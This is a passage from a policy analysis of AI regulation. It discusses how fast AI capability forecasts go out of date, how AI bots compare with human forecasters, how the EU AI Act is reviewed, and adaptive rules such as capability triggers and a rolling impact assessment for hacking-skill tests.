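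In November the group brought its forecasts forward. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. They now think a company will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers with AI in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

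It is too early to check these new forecast dates. They depend heavily on METR's estimate, which METR thought could reasonably be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But the revision shows how quickly a careful forecast can go out of date. An assessment that quoted the August dates would have been outdated before most governments could finish a public consultation.

### AI systems as forecasters

Officials might keep their forecasts current by having AI systems make them. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did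 much worse than the team of the best ten.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville judged that AI was close to competing with them, and a bot was leading a Metaculus forecasting competition open to both people and bots.

A department could therefore rerun a set of forecasts every month at little cost. It would still need to check their accuracy on its own subject, because success in these contests does not guarantee accurate predictions of what firms will spend on a new law. Matching skilled humans is also not enough when those humans share a bias, as superforecasters did about AI.

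### Does the contrast hold?

The claim that errors in forecasts of regulatory costs are moderate and well understood needs qualifying, and so does the claim that errors in forecasts of AI capabilities run in one direction and can change what a rule is about.

Cost estimates are typically off by a factor of two, which is moderate, but a few are off by much more. Errors in benefit estimates also lean strongly in one direction, by 19 to two in OMB's sample, so consistent bias is not unique to AI forecasts.

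The people who consistently underestimated AI progress were mainly those officials are most likely to consult, such as academic experts and professional forecasters. Those who expected the fastest progress were often about right or too early. Todd's results are also less independent of one another than results for a list of regulations, because a small number of leading models set the records on most of these tests. Many of the misses therefore reflect the same surprise, that progress stayed fast after 2024.

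Comparing scores understates the largest errors in capability forecasts, because a score cannot exceed 100%. Todd expected models to solve 32% of the problems, and they solved 94%, about three times as many. The expected failure rate was 68%, and the models failed on 6%, about one-eleventh as many.

The last part of the contrast is the most persuasive. If the Commission had doubled its estimate of paperwork hours in 2021, the AI Act would have looked twice as expensive but would have covered the same products. Its failure to foresee general-purpose models left out a whole class of products. Ordinary rules can also grow beyond their original scope. Critics say that Superfund, the American programme for toxic waste, began as a plan to clean up a few big sites and became enormous. Harrington and colleagues exclude such cases because they are hard to test, which makes ordinary cost errors look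 less serious than they are.

### What an appraiser could correct

The evidence does not support reducing every cost estimate on the grounds that regulators overestimate costs. Suppose a duty covers 10,000 AI systems, costs €10,000 per system (€100 million in total) and brings benefits of €150 million.

| What happens | Cost | Benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | €100 million | €150 million | €50 million |
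| Half the developers ignore the duty | €50 million | €75 million | €25 million |
| A new tool halves the cost per system | €50 million | €150 million | €100 million |

Costs are half the forecast in both of the last two rows, but the rule does worse than expected in one and better in the other. An appraiser should therefore estimate compliance separately and apply that estimate to both costs and benefits. The appraiser should also be at least as sceptical of forecast benefits as of forecast costs. For unit costs, a sensible default is to keep the central estimate and test half and double that figure. A lower central estimate is easier to defend when a rule lets firms choose how to comply, because unexpected savings have been most consistent under flexible rules.

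For AI capabilities, the simplest correction is to test earlier dates. If most forecasters made the three-hour prediction in August 2025, they expected it to take 16 months, and it took about eight. Halving the forecast time is therefore a reasonable test, and FrontierMath would justify a larger cut. Suppose officials expect AI to be able to do something dangerous in six years, and a rule against it would apply in three. If the forecast time is halved, AI gains the ability just as the rule starts to apply, and if it is quartered, AI gains it 18 months before the rule.

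Those dates should accompany the central forecast rather than replace it, because forecasters learn from their mistakes. Todd reports that his predictions improved once he had corrected his two errors at the end of 2025. An official who halved the time remaining until the AI Futures Project's November dates would be correcting for a mistake the forecasters had already corrected.

The correction should also vary by harm. A few people can misuse a new capability as soon as they have access, so an assessment of cyberattacks should use the earlier dates. Biased hiring software does most of its damage once many employers use it. Adoption can be slower than officials expect, as it apparently was after the Commission's 2021 forecast for EU firms. An assessment that used the earlier dates for every harm would probably overestimate the harm from hiring software in the rule's first years, and therefore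 the benefit of regulating it.

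## Rules designed to be revised

A government that tests earlier dates for AI progress can still be surprised. It can prepare through adaptive regulation, in which rules are written with planned monitoring, review and revision. In *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, Bennear and Wiener distinguish rules that a regulator has to revise from rules that adjust automatically. American air-quality standards change only when the regulator reviews them, whereas a carbon market can automatically release extra permits from a reserve. Automatic adjustment is faster, but it can change less, and the regulator needs enough data to set the thresholds in advance.

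Governments can build revision into a rule in six main ways:

| Device | What someone has to measure | Who decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Costs, compliance and harm since the rule began | The agency, then often the legislature | The review comes late, or before there is evidence |
| Expiry date | Whether the rule is still worth having | The legislature | A useful rule lapses, or legislators renew a bad one without checking |
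| Power to change a threshold | How well the threshold identifies risky products | The regulator, within legal limits | The law fixes the wrong quantity, and the regulator can change only the number |
| Capability trigger | What the best models can do | Legislators in advance, using testers' results | The test stops being informative, or a developer avoids it |
| Time-limited trial | Benefits and harms among participants | The regulator | The trial is too small or too short to reveal the harm |
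| Duty to report data | Incidents, use and costs | Developers, who judge first what they must report | Developers leave incidents out |

### What happened to promised reviews

US agencies have often promised to review their rules but have seldom changed them as a result. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined 32 US federal initiatives for reopening existing rules. They looked for programmes that had committed in advance to reconsider a rule and had gathered new evidence to do so. Only five did both, covering air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Another six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept one. The road-safety agency did study the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no rule that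 had changed as a result.

The survey is old and was partly informal, so five out of 32 is not a reliable success rate. The successful cases are more useful. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality standards every five years. The agency has often been late and began several reviews only after people sued, but it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. It also changed which airborne particles it measured, from all suspended particles to those under 10 micrometres and later those under 2.5, because studies had linked the smaller ones to more harm. Congress had funded a ten-year research effort on particles, which gave the reviewers new evidence to consider.

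All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates air accidents and near misses, but the aviation regulator decides what to do about them. Authorities have adopted more than 80% of the board's 10,000-plus safety recommendations across all forms of transport. Reviews also need a steady budget. The nutrition reviews took place about every five years until their core funding ended, and after that they happened only when someone could assemble a group of sponsors.

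Most American reviews have had a less promising design. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021) reports that every president since the 1970s has called for them, but the government has almost always asked the agency that wrote a rule to review it, one rule at a time. An agency may be reluctant to find fault with its own work. Reviewing rules one at a time also cannot reveal an error common to many of them, such as a tendency to overestimate how many firms will comply.

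### When a rule should expire

A rule with an expiry date lapses if legislators do nothing. That can be valuable because, as The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) observes, rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited. But an expiry date does not guarantee a serious review. The US Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, after ten years, while it repeatedly extended expiring surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. Neither outcome shows that legislators had studied how well the law worked.

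Suppose legislators are equally likely to fail to act whether a rule is outdated or still useful. An expiry date is then better than a permanent rule only if

p × C > (1 − p) × G

Here p is the chance that the rule is outdated by the expiry date, C is the yearly net cost of keeping an outdated rule, and G is the yearly net gain from a useful one. If C is €40 million and G is €100 million, the rule should expire only if p exceeds 71%. After three years, p could easily be that high for a technical threshold for AI models, but this is much less likely for a whole law against discrimination in hiring.

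The AI Act empowers the Commission to amend certain parts of the Act for five years from August 2024, and this power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal prevents the power from lapsing by accident, but legislators are not required to consider how the Commission has used it.

### The AI Act's first yearly review

The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out an unusually full timetable for reviewing the Act. The Commission must check the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. It must report on the broader high-risk categories and on supervision by August 2028, evaluate the whole law by August 2029, and assess enforcement by August 2031. By the 2029 evaluation, the postponed duties will have applied for 20 months to listed uses such as hiring, but only 12 months to AI in regulated products.

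The European Commission's first yearly check, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), was late. It appeared in May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. It drew on 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had collected, mostly from news reports, between January 2024 and May 2025, so the newest were almost a year old. One member state had suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure, but the Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk sufficiently and marked it for monitoring. AISI reported the first successful attack by a model on its small simulated network in April 2026, about 11 months after the incident data ended.

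Most of the member states consulted thought it was too early to change either list, because enforcement had not begun and the high-risk duties did not yet apply. That is reasonable, but postponing a duty also postpones the evidence for revising it. The Commission's public consultation was also weak evidence. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 respondents proposed new bans and around 20% proposed changes to the high-risk list, but the Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as satisfied.

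The review did identify one gap, concerning AI-generated sexual images, which the omnibus has since banned. The Council had asked for that ban about two months before the review, so the review confirmed a problem that legislators were already addressing.

The yearly check does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, the fastest-changing part of the technology. The EU's AI Office does monitor these models, which is useful but does not oblige anyone to reconsider a rule. In November 2026, for example, it presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

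California's 2025 law on frontier models also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. The recommendations go to the legislature, which can ignore them, and there is no record yet of how it responds.

### Thresholds, triggers and trials

A power to change a threshold can keep one bad number from making a law outdated. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the true gap between the model's cost and the threshold is smaller.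 Still, under the bill, California would have needed a new law to lower the threshold.

The European Commission can itself add or remove high-risk uses under the AI Act, although new uses must fall within one of the Act's eight areas. Only legislators can add a ban. Revision powers can also make a law less strict. For example, the amended text in *AI Act Documents* gives the Commission until August 2027 to adopt further rules under a provision that limits high-risk duties where product-safety law already protects people equally well.

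Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes that legislators set duties in advance that start or tighten as AI reaches set levels of capability or harm. Several AI companies have made voluntary pledges of this kind. Skladany considers the pledges insufficient because they do not bind every developer, carry no penalties, and leave each company to decide what is safe enough.

Triggers work best when the measurement is clear and comes before the damage. A test of whether a model can break into a network might meet both conditions for a while. Job losses, another trigger Skladany suggests, meet neither condition, because unemployment rises for many reasons and people have already lost their jobs by the time it does. A trigger set too low imposes unnecessary duties, an error that is harder to notice than a missed danger.

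Trials can find harms that laboratory tests miss, but small trials miss rare ones. If an AI product seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing the harm. Drug regulators have the same problem, so they continue to monitor medicines after approval. McCray and colleagues call the older American monitoring system weak, partly because it relied on busy doctors to suspect the drug, doubt the treatment they had chosen and take the time to file a report.

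AI developers have even more reason to stay silent about their own failures. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the EU's reporting duty has important limits, and that regulators need to interpret it broadly to avoid missing incidents like those of 2026, including a breach of an Australian government health portal. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standard system for tracking AI's harms, with independent verification. That would help because every other device in the table depends on such data.

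### Four features that need different responses

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has long worked on adaptive regulation. He helped organise a 2016 conference, recorded in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), that compared fields such as natural hazards, self-driving cars and synthetic biology. In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, published by George Washington University in September 2026, Arden Rowell and Wiener propose a different response to each of the four features that make emerging technologies hard to regulate.

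Regulators who begin with little information should review a rule after adopting it and correct it. If the technology keeps changing, they should repeat the review and update the rule each time. They should write scenarios for extreme outcomes beforehand, because a review after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

Where people are likely to get round a rule, Rowell and Wiener recommend combining prevention with measures that help society cope. If a regulator restricts models that can attack hospitals, some developers may move abroad or keep their models just below the rule's threshold. Backup systems in hospitals would still reduce the damage from an attack. An assessment that considers only how well a rule prevents attacks would undervalue those backups.

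### Radical optionality

All of this assumes that a government has a rule to revise. For governments that do not, Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", which means avoiding heavy rules on AI for now and spending generously on the information, staff and legal powers needed to regulate well later.

The argument has four premises. AI may transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight. The institutions for that oversight take years to build. Governments therefore have to start building them before they know what the rules should be.

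Winter and Bullock would begin with duties to publish safety policies and to report more sensitive information confidentially to the government, and then add independent audits. They also want whistleblower protection, more government testing, better security against model theft, and faster hiring of experts. They would have legislators let an agency define which models a law covers.

The case for this package is that it gives up little innovation. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required roughly five companies to send one email every few months. Detailed rules written too early can also turn out to be useless. The United States regulated digital home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of that law obsolete. Under the package, governments would give up a little innovation in exchange for option value, the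 benefit of keeping their choices open.

Winter and Bullock go further and recommend almost unlimited spending, arguing that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. That holds only if success is worth at least 20 times the cost, or €20 billion for a €1 billion programme. Preventing a catastrophe could plausibly be worth that much, but the same reasoning would justify almost any programme with a similar aim, so officials would still have to compare them.

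**Governments may never build the capacity.** They could follow only the half of the advice that costs nothing. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the EU gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that the EU and the United States struggle to hire AI experts. Bullock (2026) points to Britain as a success because AISI has ten times the funding of its American counterpart. But Britain still has no law that would let AISI examine a model without the developer's consent.

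We can estimate how much this matters from the earlier example of waiting, in which the rule costs 40 and the chance of harm is 30%. Suppose a harmful use does 60 of damage in each period. A prepared government that waits one period has an expected loss of 30, while an unprepared one that needs four more periods to pass the rule has an expected loss of 102. Acting now costs 40, so waiting is better only if the chance of being prepared is above 86%. If the damage is 20 per period, that chance need only be above 8%.

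Much of the new institutional capacity would arrive too late if institutions take years to build and the AI Futures Project is right that AI could replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation alone may stop being enough once severe risks appear, but they do not specify what evidence should end the period of restraint, which makes that period easy to extend.

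Some libertarians have the opposite worry, that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting and testing give officials little power to abuse, and that elected bodies can supervise those officials. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use those against its opponents.

**Revision creates uncertainty for firms.** A testing system that costs €3 million and lasts six years costs €500,000 a year. If a revised rule makes it useless after two years, it will have cost €1.5 million a year. Firms may also delay compliance if they expect a rule to change. The EU rewarded those that had waited when it postponed its high-risk duties six days before they were due. Skladany replies that triggers announced in advance make regulation more stable, because developers know what will happen and when. This is true of automatic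 changes but not of open-ended annual reviews, so a law should limit how much a regulator can change at once and require it to give firms notice.

**Each review gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules.** Unlike most companies, citizens' groups often cannot afford to argue the same point every year. McCray and colleagues suggest this is one reason these groups have not campaigned for regular reviews, even of rules they dislike. In the consultation for the AI Act's first review, companies submitted 150 responses, civil society organisations 56 and consumer organisations five. Most respondents did not call for removing anything from the lists, although some may have skipped the question. Delaying regulation does not avoid the problem, because an unregulated industry also grows richer and better organised. If an independent body is responsible for the evidence, as in American air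 safety, lobbyists at least cannot easily change the facts behind the decision.

### A rolling assessment

An impact assessment can also be designed to be revised. *Evidence-First Regulation*, by Steven Wegener, proposes scheduled, non-binding review points that connect an assessment's original assumptions to the later evaluation. Officials could make this stricter by deciding in advance which results would reopen the assessment and how they would respond.

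Suppose a law requires developers to test their most capable models for hacking skills before release and fix the weaknesses they find in the models' safeguards. Officials expect it to cover 20 models a year at €2 million each, a total of €40 million. They expect AI-assisted attacks to cause €600 million of damage a year without the law, and they think the tests will prevent a tenth of that. The benefit is €60 million a year, for a net gain of €20 million.

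| Assumption | Indicator | Assessment reopens at | Action prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test works for tasks of up to 100 hours | Length of hacking task that the best model completes half the time | 44 hours | Start building the next test |
| The law covers 20 models a year | Models registered | 30 models | Raise the threshold to exclude weaker models |
| Testing costs €2 million per model | Audited costs of a sample of developers | €3 million | Drop the least informative tests |
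| Developers fix what the tests find | Share of weaknesses still present after release | One third | Let the regulator delay a release |
| Attacks would cause €600 million of damage a year | Insurance claims and incident reports, plus the damage prevented | Under €400 million or over €1.2 billion | Test only the strongest models, or send a prepared bill on staged release to the legislature |

Most of these values are break-even points. At 30 models, or at €3 million per model, the cost rises to €60 million and the net gain disappears. The benefit falls to about €40 million if developers leave a third of the weaknesses in place, or if the expected damage is only €400 million. The upper limit of €1.2 billion is a judgement about when tests alone are too weak.

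Several small changes can together make the law do more harm than good, even if none of them reaches its limit. This happens with 25 models at €2.5 million each, when the law costs €62.5 million. Officials should therefore recalculate the net gain every quarter and reopen the assessment if it falls to zero.

The 44-hour figure allows for the time needed to respond. AISI took five months to build its hardest cyber range. METR has found, mostly on software tasks, that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 129 days. If that rate holds, the length grows about 2.3-fold in five months, from 44 hours to 100. If the doubling time fell to 60 days, work on the next test would have to start at 17 hours. Yearly checks would be too slow in either case, because even at METR's rate the length grows about sevenfold in a year. At the same rate, it grows about 1.6-fold between quarterly checks.

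An independent testing institute would publish the indicators, and the regulator would take the prepared action within limits set by the law. Only the bill on staged release would need a vote. A missing or late figure should also reopen the assessment. Otherwise, a developer could keep a convenient rule in place by withholding data. None of the five indicators would reveal a harm that officials had never considered, so a panel outside the regulator should be able to reopen the assessment by describing a plausible harm of this kind, even if it cannot yet estimate the loss.
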